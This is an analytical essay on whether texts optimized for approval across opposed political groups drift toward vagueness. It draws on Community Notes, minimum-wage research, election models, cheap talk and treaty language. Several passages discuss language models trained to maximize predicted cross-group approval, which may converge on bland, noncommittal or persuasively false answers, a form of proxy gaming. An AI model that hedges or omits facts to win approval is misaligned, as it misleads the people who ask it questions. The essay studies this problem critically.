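# Vague and Noncommittal Answers from Optimizing for Approval across Political Groups

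## Why approval from opposed groups can favor saying less

Cross-group approval means favorable ratings of a text from members of groups that usually disagree, such as left and right. Some systems use it as a sign that a text is accurate or fair. The social network X uses it to decide which fact-checks to show its users, and AI researchers have proposed it as a way to train language models and as a definition of political neutrality. Election candidates and treaty drafters have long faced a similar task, because they also need people with opposed views to accept the same words. The common worry is that writers under this pressure hedge, skip awkward facts or stay general, since a text that commits to little gives people little to object to. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed.

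On April 1, 2024, California, for example, raised the hourly minimum wage from $16 to $20 for workers at fast-food chains with more than 60 locations nationwide. People have argued ever since about whether the raise eliminated jobs. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published research that found a decline in fast-food employment. A 2026 press release from the Governor of California, *What Fox News won’t report*, put the job loss at "ZERO".

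Economists disagree too, though by less. *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* (Clemens, Edwards and colleagues, 2025) compared employment in California with an estimate of what it would have been without the law. After one year, employment was 3 percent lower in one government dataset and 1.5 percent lower in another, and after two years it was about 3.5 percent lower in both. *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) used the same two data sources and found effects close to zero. Its 32 elasticities (the percentage change in employment for each 1 percent rise in wages) range from −0.29 to +0.26. Wages rose about 7 percent, so these estimates imply anything from a 2 percent loss of jobs to a gain of nearly 2 percent.

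Suppose someone asks whether the law cost jobs. Here are three answers they might get:

- "The law cut fast-food employment by about 3 percent in its first year."
- "Probably somewhere between a loss of 3.5 percent and a small gain. Researchers using the same government data disagree about where in that range."
- "The law may have affected employment in some ways, and its impact remains a subject of debate."

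The 3 percent answer is specific, and it could be wrong. The answer with the range conveys uncertainty but still rules out many possibilities. A reader who feared that one job in ten had disappeared would learn that the estimates are far from that. The "subject of debate" answer would be true whatever had happened to employment, and it is the only one that neither a union organizer nor a franchise owner has reason to dispute.

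### Approval as a stand-in for truth

The main reason to score texts by cross-group approval is that the alternatives are bad. Checking facts takes time and expertise, and a simple majority vote lets the group with more raters decide. If only Democrats like a fact-check of a Republican senator, it might be accurate, or they might just find it satisfying. If Republicans like it too, partisanship no longer explains the rating, and accuracy becomes a more likely explanation.

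*Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) addresses a different concern, that platforms reward divisive posts when they rank by engagement. It discusses ranking a post highly when both sides like it. Community Notes, the fact-checking program on X, uses a bridging algorithm that shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. There is some evidence that this helps. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compared the program before and after it adopted the bridging rule. Afterwards, contributors split less along ideological lines and outside evaluations rated more of the notes as helpful, but negative interactions between contributors increased.

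In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) make a careful case for judging AI answers by whether both sides approve of them. They accept that approval isn't the same as truth, and their study covers only questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon. But they still expect approval from both sides to favor factual accuracy. They reason that people won't approve of a weak argument for their own side and will object to a misleading argument for the other, so a text that pleases both should contain good arguments. They leave this for future work to test. The reasoning is decent for texts that argue for something, but it offers much less protection against texts that make no argument.

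Approval here is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once someone optimizes it. Among notes that people wrote for ordinary reasons, the widely approved ones may well be more accurate. But once writers aim for approval itself, they will find whatever raises it, whether or not it makes their notes more accurate.

The harm from optimizing for approval depends on how hard writers optimize. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a version of Goodhart's law for AI agents. Unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the real goal, a capable enough agent that maximizes the proxy does worse than one that ignores it. An agent with limited abilities can still benefit from the same proxy. By analogy, a target that would badly distort a model trained on many thousands of drafts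 may do little damage when a volunteer uses it to write a few notes a week.

We can't tell from Goodhart's law alone which way the texts will drift. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, by Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom are on the Community Notes team at X, lists two possibilities: persuasive notes that happen to be false, and notes in a single "optimally inoffensive" style. It predicts that a model trained naively to maximize predicted approval would quickly settle on something safe and bland. A simple argument from probability gives a reason to expect blandness, at least.

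### The entailment argument

Claim A entails claim B when B is true in every situation where A is true. For example, "employment fell by more than 2 percent" entails "employment fell". Anyone with consistent beliefs must therefore consider B at least as probable as A.

If claim A implies a weaker claim B, every rater, whatever their politics, gives B at least as high a probability as A. Let L(A) be the probability that a left-leaning group gives to A, and R(A) the probability that a right-leaning group gives to it. Then L(A) ≤ L(B) and R(A) ≤ R(B). Suppose each claim is scored by the lower of its two probabilities, so that it scores well only if both groups believe it. The inequalities mean that weakening A to B never lowers the score, and the score rises if both groups give some probability to the extra possibilities that B allows. Weakening a claim also never lowers the average or product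 of the two probabilities, or any other score that never falls when a group's belief in the claim rises.

Take three possible outcomes for employment after a minimum wage law: a fall of more than 2 percent, a fall of up to 2 percent, and no fall. Suppose group L gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while group R gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. (These numbers are invented, and which party holds which view makes no difference.) Here is every claim one can build from the three outcomes:

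| Claim about employment | Group L | Group R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fell by more than 2% | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| It fell by up to 2% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| It did not fall | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| It fell | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| It did not fall by more than 2% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| It fell by more than 2%, or not at all | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| It fell or did not fall | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A writer who starts with "it fell by more than 2 percent" gets a score of 0.1. Cutting the number and writing "it fell" raises the score to 0.4. Writing "it fell or did not fall", which is true whatever happened to employment, gets a perfect score. These scores don't depend on how employment actually changed. If it had fallen by 3 percent, "it fell by more than 2 percent" would be both correct and specific, but it would still tie for the lowest score.

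Political disagreement makes this incentive much stronger, though the incentive exists without it. If only group L rated answers, its favorite claim would score 0.7, and the writer could gain 0.3 by saying nothing. When group R also rates them, the writer gains 0.9 by saying nothing.

The claim in the row that scores 0.7, "It fell by more than 2 percent, or not at all," scores higher than every other claim that rules anything out, because it includes each group's favorite outcome. Yet neither group would offer it as a guess. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) defend a rule that a sensible guess never includes one answer while leaving out a more probable one. This claim breaks the rule for both groups, because each thinks a small fall is more likely than the other group's favorite. Several of the real estimates in the California case are also small falls. So a score based on approval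 can push a writer to name the two camps' positions and skip the middle, even when the middle is a serious possibility.

### Do raters put up with empty answers?

The argument rests on the assumption that approval depends only on how probable a claim seems. That assumption can fail because readers may get annoyed with a text that tells them nothing.

In some settings, people clearly prefer an informative answer to a vague one, even when the informative answer is wrong. Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describe an experiment in which people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300". The experimenters told them that the right answer was 159. Ninety percent still preferred "140–150", although only the wider range contained the right answer. Dorst and Mandelkern offer a similar explanation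 for the conjunction fallacy, where people sometimes rank a narrower claim as more probable than a broader one that it entails. They think people are judging how good the claim is as a guess, and a good guess has to be informative.

But not everyone judges this way. In *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025) showed people urns holding 12 balls in four colors and had them rate guesses about which color would be drawn. The guesses ranged from naming the most common color to naming all four. A model based only on probability best fitted the ratings of 38 of the 77 participants, who rated the guess that named every color highest. Many of the rest preferred shorter guesses when one color dominated. When 64 people wrote their own guesses in a further study, naming all four colors was the most popular answer only for an urn with equal numbers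 of each color.

That contrast between rating and composing is a problem for approval systems, since they rely on ratings. Red balls also have nothing to do with party loyalty. The UN respondents knew the correct answer, so they could see that "140–150" was close. A partisan who reads an unwelcome figure on job losses has no correct answer to compare it with, and may think it is false.

The best evidence against the simple version of the argument comes from *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers studied four discussions on Polis, a platform where people post short proposals and vote on each other's. They scored each proposal by the lower of two opinion groups' agreement rates, much like the table above, and measured ambiguity by how much simulated readers disagreed or wavered about which concrete cases the proposal would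 permit. They hypothesized that ambiguous proposals would win broader support, but found no reliable sign of this in any of the four discussions. In a separate set of AI-drafted group statements, the more ambiguous ones drew fewer "strongly agree" ratings and more lukewarm ones, and ambiguity made little difference among people who disagreed.

This makes it less likely that vagueness reliably wins approval from opposed groups. It doesn't show whether the same is true of fact-checks, because these were proposals about what governments should do. The people writing on Polis also weren't training to maximize the score, and Goodhart's law predicts problems when a score is heavily optimized.

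### Five ways to commit to less

A text is truthful if what it asserts is true, and informative if it helps readers settle the question they asked. "It fell or did not fall" is truthful but uninformative, so checking a text for errors won't show whether it is informative. Honest writers also say less when they don't know enough, but they become less definite as the evidence gets weaker, while evasive writers do so as the topic gets more politically heated.

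Hedged claims are the most familiar kind. "The law may have reduced employment" is compatible with all three outcomes in the table. "The law probably eliminated some jobs, but fewer than one in twenty" is also hedged but is still informative. Hedging becomes evasive when it expresses more uncertainty than the evidence warrants. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, discusses a forecaster who puts the chance of a famine declaration at 12 percent and is tempted to write "pretty unlikely" to avoid seeming overconfident. Lewis recommends keeping the number and saying separately how firm it is.

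A claim can also be vague without any hedge. "The law had an impact on the fast-food labor market" sounds confident but rules out almost nothing, and software that counts words like "may" would miss it. An imprecise answer is honest when the speaker can't support a more precise one. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people answering from memory deliberately adjust how precise they are to balance accuracy against informativeness.

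Omissions are harder to spot than vague wording, because every remaining sentence can be true and precise. "Fast-food pay in California went up by about 7 percent" would upset few people on either side, but it doesn't answer a question about jobs. The entailment argument also applies here, because "pay rose and employment fell" entails "pay rose". Leaving out facts is fine when they don't bear on the question.

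False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favors one. "Some economists find job losses and others don't" is a fair, if thin, summary of the research on employment. "Some economists find that pay rose and others don't" would be false balance, because Dube found a raise of about 7 percent, the Cato Institute found one of about 8 percent, and a Berkeley study that found no job losses put the raise at 11 percent for eligible workers, according to Fortune (2026). *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for mentioning other views may produce "some say X, others say Y" whether or not a real alternative exists.

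A chatbot can also decline to answer, and a volunteer can leave a note unwritten. Whether silence helps them depends on the system, because raters can mark down a refusal but never see a missing note. Answering "I don't know" is different because it at least tells the reader where the speaker's knowledge stops. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who knew little often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, apparently to avoid sounding useless, and that a "don't know" option let them avoid doing this. A writer who has read the employment studies and declines to discuss them can't give lack of knowledge as the reason.

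## Candidates before divided voters: formal models of strategic ambiguity

Election candidates are the best-studied case of a speaker who has to please a divided audience. Voters with opposed views hear the same speech, and the candidate needs enough of them to like it. Strategic ambiguity is the deliberate use of wording that different audiences can read differently. In 1952, for example, Dwight Eisenhower promised "I shall go to Korea" as a way of ending the war there, but did not say what he would do once he arrived.

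In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, Tomz and Van Houweling (2009) measured how often candidates are vague. They examined 44 debates from the 2008 US presidential campaign, 40 of them held during the primaries, and found 429 statements about how high taxes should be. In 48 percent of the statements, the candidate named a specific change or promised to keep taxes as they were. In another 41 percent, the candidate gave a direction but no amount. Only 1 percent gave no hint of the direction.

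Theorists have tried to explain this for more than fifty years. Their starting point is awkward, because in the simplest model vagueness loses votes.

### The cost of a vague promise

*The Strategy of Ambiguity* (Shepsle, 1972) treats a vague platform as a lottery over policies. Voters don't know which policy they will get, but they have some idea how likely each one is.

Suppose the minimum wage is $16 and one candidate promises to raise it to $20. Her rival promises "a real raise", and voters think $18, $20 and $22 are equally likely. Let v be the wage a voter wants and x the wage the voter gets. A common assumption is that the voter's loss is (x − v)², so that a policy twice as far away is four times as bad. If x has mean μ and variance σ², the voter's expected utility is:

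E[−(x − v)²] = −(μ − v)² − σ²

This follows from writing x − v as (x − μ) + (μ − v) and squaring it. The square of the first term averages σ², the square of the second is the constant (μ − v)², and the cross term averages zero because x − μ averages zero.

In the example, μ is 20 and σ² is about 2.67. A voter who wants $18 loses 4 under the precise candidate and 6.67 under the vague one. A voter who wants $20 loses nothing under the precise candidate and 2.67 under the vague one. The gap is σ² for every voter, since σ² doesn't depend on v, so vagueness reduces a candidate's support across the left, middle and right.

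The rival can't fix this by moving the midpoint of her range either, if the precise candidate already stands at the median voter's favorite policy. Suppose the rival's midpoint is higher. Then the median voter and everyone who wants a lower wage, who together form a majority, are closer to the precise candidate and also avoid the variance by choosing that candidate.

### What would make vagueness pay

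Since real candidates are vague anyway, the model must be missing something. Theorists have proposed several candidates for the missing piece.

Shepsle's own answer was that some voters like to gamble. Suppose a voter's loss is the square root of the distance between the policy and the one they want, so each further dollar away adds less to the loss. A voter who wants to keep the wage at $16 loses 2 if it goes to $20. Under "a real raise" the average loss is 1.95, because the chance of $18 outweighs the risk of $22. A voter who wants exactly $20 still prefers the precise promise, because any other wage would be worse.

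It is unclear whether voters like risk, as Shepsle's argument requires. Callander and Wilson (2008), in *Context-dependent voting and political ambiguity*, say the evidence shows that voters are, on average, somewhat averse to risk, and they cite a 2007 study by Berinsky and Lewis among others. Tomz and Van Houweling cite the same study for the conclusion that most American voters are neutral about risk. Neither reading supports Shepsle's assumption, although Tomz and Van Houweling also mention a study of Mexican voters who seemed willing to gamble on an untested party.

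Another approach is to assume that voters dislike vagueness and explain what candidates gain from it. *Strategic Ambiguity in Electoral Competition* (Aragonès and Neeman, 1996) models this gain as freedom to choose policy after the election. Candidates don't lie, so a specific promise would limit what they could do in office. Each candidate first picks an ideological position and then a range of policies extending a distance a on either side of it. Voters treat every policy in the range as equally likely, and the resulting variance lowers their expected utility by a²/3. The candidate's payoff is the probability of winning multiplied by (k + a²), where k is the value of winning in itself and a² is the value of the freedom to choose policy.

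The candidates know only that the median voter's favorite policy lies between 0 and 1. If k is above about 2.06, they care mostly about winning, so both stand at ½ and make precise promises. If k is below 1.33, they move apart to −¼ and 1¼ and make vague promises, with a² = 4.5 − k. For values of k in between, either outcome can happen. When k = 1, each platform is about 3.7 units wide, nearly four times the width of the range that could contain the median voter's favorite policy.

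The candidates move apart ideologically so that both can be vague without losing many voters to each other. Similarly, two shops might choose opposite ends of a street so that they don't have to match each other's prices and can both charge more. The candidates' vagueness leaves voters worse off, since no one on the ballot offers them a precise platform.

Alesina and Cukierman (1987), in *The Politics of Ambiguity*, also give politicians a reason to be unclear. By "ambiguity" they mean noise between the policy an incumbent chooses and the result voters see, not vague wording. Without noise, voters could work out the incumbent's real preferences from the result, so acting moderate before an election would be pointless. With some noise, an incumbent can compromise a little on ideology for a better chance of re-election. In some versions of the model, the incumbent wants noise even when voters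 are risk-averse.

Other models add audiences or uncertainty. In *Ambiguity and Extremism in Elections*, a candidate announces a range of positions to appeal to both the median voter and campaign donors. Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton, in *Ambiguity and Representation*, treat an election as a choice about how much discretion to delegate to a politician. In their model, the more moderate candidate wins with a platform that is vaguer than voters would like. Vague candidates therefore win more often because they are more moderate, though election results alone could easily suggest that vagueness itself wins votes.

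Callander and Wilson instead assume that voters judge each candidate partly against the other, and that a given gap between the two matters more when both are close to what the voter wants. For example, a voter who wants $16 might choose between a precise candidate at $20 and a vague one who will deliver either $18 or $22. If the vague candidate delivers $18, she is $2 from the voter's ideal and her rival is $4 away. If she delivers $22, she is $6 away and her rival is still $4 away. Under one of the paper's formulas, these comparisons score +0.17 and −0.10, so she comes out slightly ahead on average. By symmetry, a voter who wants $24 also favors her, but a voter who wants $20 prefers the precise candidate.

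If voters give these comparisons enough weight, both candidates become vague. Each offers a mix of the centrist voters' favorite policy and a policy far out on the candidate's own side. Callander and Wilson prove that voters are then worse off than if candidates could only make precise promises, even though the voters' own taste for vagueness led the candidates to be vague.

The explanation closest to the everyday idea of strategic ambiguity is that people read their own views into vague words. In the wage example, a voter who wants $18 might hear "a real raise" as about $18, and a voter who wants $22 might hear it as about $22. Each would lose 4 with the candidate who promised $20. Each expects to lose at most 2.67, the loss from variance, with the vague candidate, so both prefer her, even though they can't both be right about what she will do.

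### Do voters punish vague candidates?

In August 2007, Tomz and Van Houweling ran survey experiments with 1,001 American adults. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale, from a large increase in government services to a large decrease, and then chose between pairs of candidates. One candidate in each pair took an exact position on the scale, and the other took a position covering three points, such as wanting to "increase services" without saying how much. Half the respondents saw candidates labeled with letters and half saw Democrats and Republicans.

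The main conclusion is that vagueness doesn't repel voters and may attract them. Overall, respondents chose the vague candidate half the time, both with and without party labels, but the rate differed greatly between two kinds of pairing.

When the precise candidate stood exactly in the middle of the vague candidate's range and there were no party labels, only 32 percent chose the vague candidate. This is the cleanest test of the variance formula, and most people chose as it predicts. The researchers warn, however, that respondents may have taken the vagueness as a criticism because nothing else distinguished the candidates. When the voter stood between the two candidates, equally far from the precise position and the middle of the vague range, 64 percent chose the vague candidate, contrary to the formula's prediction. These voters may have been hoping for a position at the end of the range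 closer to their own.

When candidates had no party labels, people who said they avoid risks were 9 percentage points less likely to pick the vague candidate. People who were extremely sure of their own position were also about 9 points less likely to, though that estimate is less certain. But a quarter of respondents chose the vague candidate even when the precise one held exactly their position, which neither risk-taking nor wishful thinking could explain. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that some voters simply value flexibility.

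When candidates had party labels, people showed wishful thinking when they guessed where a vague candidate stood. They placed their own party's candidate 0.32 scale points closer to themselves than the middle of the range. They placed the other party's candidate 0.11 points further away, though this difference could be due to chance. Without labels, there was no sign that people read their own views into the vague position.

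The researchers also showed the same people matched pairs in which one candidate was vague the first time and precise the second. Among 14 people who rejected their own party's candidate when she was precise, 7 chose her when she was vague. Among 100 who chose her when she was precise, only 1 rejected her when she was vague. For the other party's candidate, being vague gained 4 people and lost 4, out of 136. These numbers are small, but vagueness helped candidates with their own side and made no net difference with the other. A cross-group approval score set by whichever group likes a text less therefore wouldn't have changed.

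A later experiment, Simas's *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, found less benefit from vagueness. It used a real candidate, Kamala Harris, whose position on health care in the 2020 presidential race was unclear. Vagueness gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, and among some respondents it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren. It also made her less popular relative to Donald Trump.

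Politicians' ordinary messages might not be very ambiguous. Sharma and Bhatt analyzed 5,000 posts by 505 members of Congress from 2013 and 2014 in *Clear Messages, Ambiguous Audiences* (2026). Human coders had labeled each post's type, partisan slant and intended audience, and on average they agreed more than 99 percent of the time. Agreement on the audience was 1.79 percentage points lower for posts about constituency matters than for attacks on opponents. Sharma and Bhatt read this as a sign that politicians keep their message clear but leave its intended audience unclear.

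I would not put much weight on either number.

 

Posts with only one coder count as perfect agreement, which inflates the 99 percent figure. Only 152 posts were about constituency matters. Coders can also agree on the label for a post that says very little, such as "I'm fighting for working families," which rules out almost no policy positions.

### One speaker, two audiences

The election models mostly describe how voters respond to a vague promise. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, ask when a speaker will tell the truth. Cheap talk is a message that does the speaker no direct harm, binds no one and can't be checked. In their model, a speaker knows which of two things is true, and each of two audiences wants to act on the truth. The speaker gains or loses depending on what each audience believes.

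Suppose a candidate knows whether she will raise the minimum wage, and she talks to workers and restaurant owners. We can compare her with a professor who is writing a reference for a student and knows whether the student is any good. The invented numbers below are what the speaker gains when an audience believes the truth instead of the opposite.

| Speaker and truth | First audience | Second audience | Total in public |
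|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate will raise the wage | Workers: +3 | Owners: −1 | +2 |
| Candidate won't raise the wage | Workers: −1 | Owners: +3 | +2 |
| Professor has a strong student | Employer: +1 | Student: +1 | +2 |
| Professor has a weak student | Employer: +1 | Student: −3 | −2 |

An audience can trust the speaker only if she does best by being honest whatever the truth is. Alone with workers, the candidate would promise a raise even if she didn't plan one, so they have no reason to believe her. Owners can't trust her in private either. In public, though, both totals are positive, so she does best by telling the truth whether or not she plans a raise. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

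A second audience can make a speaker more honest, but it has the opposite effect on the professor. He would be honest in a confidential letter to the employer. If the student will also read the letter, the professor does better to praise even a weak student, so the employer learns nothing.

Mutual discipline requires that the speaker's rewards depend on the truth. Suppose that convincing workers of a raise is always worth 3 to the candidate, and convincing owners that there won't be one is always worth 1, whatever she actually plans. If both groups believe her, promising a raise gives her 3 − 1 = 2 and ruling one out gives her 1 − 3 = −2. She will therefore promise a raise whether or not she plans one, and addressing the owners along with the workers makes her no more believable.

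Even when public honesty is possible, the speaker may prefer to say nothing. Suppose that, unless she tells them otherwise, workers will act as if a raise is coming and owners will act as if it isn't. Using the numbers in the table, she earns 3 by staying silent and 2 by being honest, whether or not a raise is coming. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a boss with two employees who both hope for the same promotion. If the boss reveals who will get it, the other will leave, so the boss says nothing and both stay.

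In the laboratory, Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found clear evidence that adding a second audience changes communication between a speaker and a listener. Speakers have even more freedom when they can talk to people separately. Salcedo (2019), in *Persuading part of an audience*, describes a politician who sends each voter a private message and needs only a majority. Voters think there is, say, a 40 percent chance that she is good for them, and they will vote for her if that rises above 50 percent. If she is good, she tells everyone. If she isn't, she picks just over half the voters at random and tells them she is. A voter who gets the message knows it might be a lie, but it is more likely to arrive when it is true, so the voter's estimate rises to about 57 percent, and she wins a majority whether or not she is good.

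### Lipman's puzzle

All these speakers can gain from being unclear, but people also use vague words like "tall" with friends they don't want to mislead. Lipman, who first wrote about this in 1999, gives "I don't know" as the entire abstract of *Why is Language Vague?* (2025).

Lipman calls a word vague if it has no sharp boundary. "Tall" is vague in this sense, and people will call the same person tall on one day and not on another. "Taller than 150 cm" is not vague, even though it rules out few adults. Lipman argues that vague words can never work better than precise ones when speaker and listener want the same thing. *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) illustrates the argument with a speaker who says "short" for 180 cm and "tall" for 190 cm, and for 185 cm picks one of the two words at random. If speaker and listener want the same thing, the speaker would pick at random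 only if both words worked equally well for 185 cm. In that case, always saying "tall" for 185 cm would work just as well, and the word would have a sharp boundary.

Égré and Spector object to Lipman's definition. People can call a square either a rectangle or a rhombus, so by that definition both words would be vague, although mathematicians define them exactly. Égré and Spector also argue that vague words are useful to a speaker who is unsure. Someone who says a guest will arrive "noonish" conveys that times near noon are more likely than times further away, which "between 11:30 and 12:30" would not convey. Franke, in *Lipman's Puzzle Revisited*, replies instead that people learn words from different examples and perceive things differently, so a word can be blurry across a population without anyone benefiting from the blurriness.

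The puzzle also depends on speaker and listener wanting the same thing. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2025) studies an auditor who estimates an asset's value at a number between 1 and 9 and will accept any reported figure within 1 of that estimate. The manager wants to report the highest figure the auditor will accept. Suppose the estimate is 4. If the auditor says "4", the manager reports 5. If the auditor truthfully says "between 3 and 5", the manager's best choice is to report 4, because anything higher risks rejection. The auditor therefore gets a more accurate report by giving a true range than by giving the exact number.

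### From voters to raters

The variance penalty doesn't apply to someone who rates a fact-check. A voter who backs "a real raise" has to live with whatever wage results, so a wider range of possible wages means more risk of a bad one. A rater who reads that a past wage law "affected employment" doesn't face that risk, and the claim is more likely to be true because it covers more possibilities. This is why the entailment argument favors weaker claims while the basic election model favors precise ones. Raters can still mark down empty answers because they dislike them or find them unhelpful, but that penalty may be smaller than σ².

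Several of the explanations for vague candidates do not apply to rated notes, because no term in office follows a note. The writer has no later decisions to keep open, and a rater's appetite for risk is irrelevant if there is nothing to gamble on. Elections also have a safeguard that rated text may lack: opponents can attack a candidate for being vague, as Walter Mondale did in the 1984 Democratic primary when he asked Gary Hart, "Where's the beef?" A rater who sees only one note may never learn what a more specific note would have contained.

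Raters could also read their own views into vague words, since this does not depend on policy risk. But the experiments give some reason to doubt that it would help an unsigned text much. Tomz and Van Houweling found the effect only when people knew that the candidate belonged to their own party, and a chatbot or an anonymous note has no party label unless readers guess one from the wording.

The work on two audiences offers the best theoretical case for cross-group approval. A writer who slants a note to please the left will lose the right's approval, and may do better to tell the truth. But this works only if raters can tell true notes from false ones well enough to affect the writer's reward. If they can't, the writer is like the candidate whose rewards are the same whatever she plans. The writer can also copy the boss who keeps both employees by staying quiet, and publish a note that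 lets each side keep believing what it already believes. A chatbot answers people one at a time, so a second audience can constrain its answers only if both sides rate the same answer.

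## Diplomatic texts that each side can read its own way

A candidate can win without the voters who dislike her wording, but diplomats often need every government involved to accept the same text. To get agreement, they have dropped words, chosen words with two meanings, and sometimes left out the subject altogether.

### A missing "the"

In June 1967, Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights. That November, UN Security Council *Resolution 242 (1967)* called for "Withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". It did not specify which territories, or how much of them.

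Negotiators created the gap deliberately by cutting "all the" from an earlier version that demanded withdrawal from "all the territories", according to My Jewish Learning's *U.N. Security Council Resolution 242*. If "territories" means "at least some territories", this is the kind of weakening that the entailment argument predicts, because leaving all of them entails leaving some. But "territories" can also mean all of them, just as a landlord who asks tenants to remove bicycles left in the hallway presumably wants all the bicycles gone.

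The French version of Resolution 242 has "des territoires occupés", which most naturally means "from the occupied territories". According to Fanack's *UNSC Resolution 242 November 22 1967*, Israel relies on the English version and holds that it need not leave all the land, while almost all other UN members hold that it must. Those members can point to the preamble, which rejects "the acquisition of territory by war". Israel's supporters can point to the right to live within secure and recognized boundaries, which suggests that the old borders might change.

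Neither Israel nor any Arab state had a seat on the Security Council in 1967, but the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides, and each could veto Resolution 242. According to Palquest, an encyclopedia of the Palestine question, the British diplomat Lord Caradon produced wording vague enough for the whole Council to accept, and the vote was unanimous. EBSCO's *United Nations Security Council Adopts Resolution 242* adds that he refused all amendments. Any clarification would have lost him the support of one side or the other.

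The resolution gave later negotiators a common starting point. Egypt and Israel named it as the basis for peace in the Camp David Accords of 1978, and Israel then returned all of Sinai. But the resolution did not settle much by itself. The UN sent the Swedish diplomat Gunnar Jarring to turn it into an agreement, and his mission ended without one in 1971, according to Milestone Documents' *UN Security Council Resolution 242 on the Arab-Israeli Conflict*. The missing article is still part of the dispute over the West Bank.

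### "Acknowledges"

The United States and China issued the Shanghai Communiqué in February 1972, at the end of Richard Nixon's visit. They had no diplomatic relations, and either could have refused to sign. The Nixon Foundation's *Creating the Shanghai Communique* (2013) reproduces the short list of points they agreed on, including that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region. The two countries wrote separate paragraphs on Taiwan.

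The Chinese paragraph is explicit. In it, as PBS recounts, Beijing called itself the sole legal government of China and called Taiwan a Chinese province. Beijing had no need to soften these claims because Washington didn't have to endorse them.

In the American paragraph, as published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the United States "acknowledges that all Chinese on either side of the Taiwan Strait maintain" that there is one China and that Taiwan belongs to it. This describes what Chinese people believe, so it would be true whether or not Taiwan is part of China. It also leaves open who should govern the one China, which was useful in 1972 because the government in Taipei claimed to govern all of it too. The United States added that it "does not challenge that position". It called the withdrawal of all its forces from Taiwan an "ultimate objective" but gave no date.

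In an apparent earlier draft, published in the US archival collection *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume E-13, Documents on China, 1969-1972*, the United States only takes "note of that position". The text also includes a remark by Premier Zhou Enlai that China had not chosen force to resolve the issue, which the final communiqué omits. If this was a draft, the later bargaining moved the American wording toward Beijing's as well as making the text vaguer.

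A late draft named every American defense treaty partner in Asia except Taiwan, and the State Department objected as soon as its officials saw the text. The negotiators solved the problem by leaving defense treaties out of the final version.

The communiqué let the two governments begin working together while they disagreed about Taiwan, and they opened full diplomatic relations in 1979. They still disagree about what Washington accepted. The English text of the 1979 communiqué uses "acknowledges", while the Chinese text uses *chengren*, usually translated as "recognize". Many people in Taiwan no longer consider themselves Chinese, so the claim about what "all Chinese" maintain fits Taiwan less well than it once did.

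### Peace, or a postponed argument

Diplomats call this technique constructive ambiguity. The Center for Israel Education's *Constructive ambiguity in Middle East peacemaking* defines it as using wording so ambiguous that both parties can accept it, typically without giving up their contradictory positions. Brookings' *When ambiguity is destructive* traces it to Henry Kissinger in the 1970s, but Resolution 242 is older than that.

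In a paper summarized by Law for Palestine, Joel Singer, who helped negotiate the 1993 Oslo Accords for Israel, describes where ambiguous text fits in a negotiation. The parties first clear up differences that are only about language. They then compromise on many substantive points, using text that means the same thing to both sides. They use ambiguous text for the few issues that remain.

Defenders of ambiguity think it can keep people talking. *What does it mean to negotiate an ambiguous peace agreement?* uses episodes from Bosnia, Northern Ireland and the Oslo process to argue that unclear terms can invite dialogue and even change a conflict, if the parties deal with them reasonably. PONARS Eurasia's *Leveraging ambiguity in foreign relations* also argues that ambiguity has benefits when all sides consent to it.

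Critics cite much of the same history and say the dispute came back. Brookings argues that constructive ambiguity prolonged the Oslo process for more than twenty years and ultimately doomed it. Middle East Quarterly's *Ambiguity, Coping and Governance* (2000) reports the complaint that vague terms let leaders sell a deal at home and then back out of it.

Singer's sequence makes this record hard to judge. If negotiators save ambiguous wording for the issues they can't resolve, ambiguous clauses will fail more often than precise ones even if the ambiguity does no harm. A fair test would compare the ambiguous clauses with what would have happened if the parties had left those issues out or walked away, which nobody can observe.

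The effects of an ambiguous text also depend heavily on what happens while the dispute remains unsettled. Over Taiwan, delay was a large part of what both governments wanted. In the West Bank, Israel built settlements during the dispute, which made a later withdrawal harder. Greenhouse gases also accumulate while governments argue about them.

### Fossil fuels, from Glasgow to Antalya

UN climate conferences decide by consensus because governments have never agreed on a voting rule. Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, blocked one in the 1990s, according to Carbon Brief's *COP28* (2023). A determined group can usually stop a text from being adopted, although consensus doesn't strictly require unanimity.

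| Conference | Early draft | Last text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, 2021 | "phasing-out of coal and subsidies for fossil fuels" | "phasedown of unabated coal power" and a phase-out of "inefficient" subsidies | Adopted |
| Dubai, 2023 | Options including "an orderly and just phase out of fossil fuels" | "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems" | Adopted |
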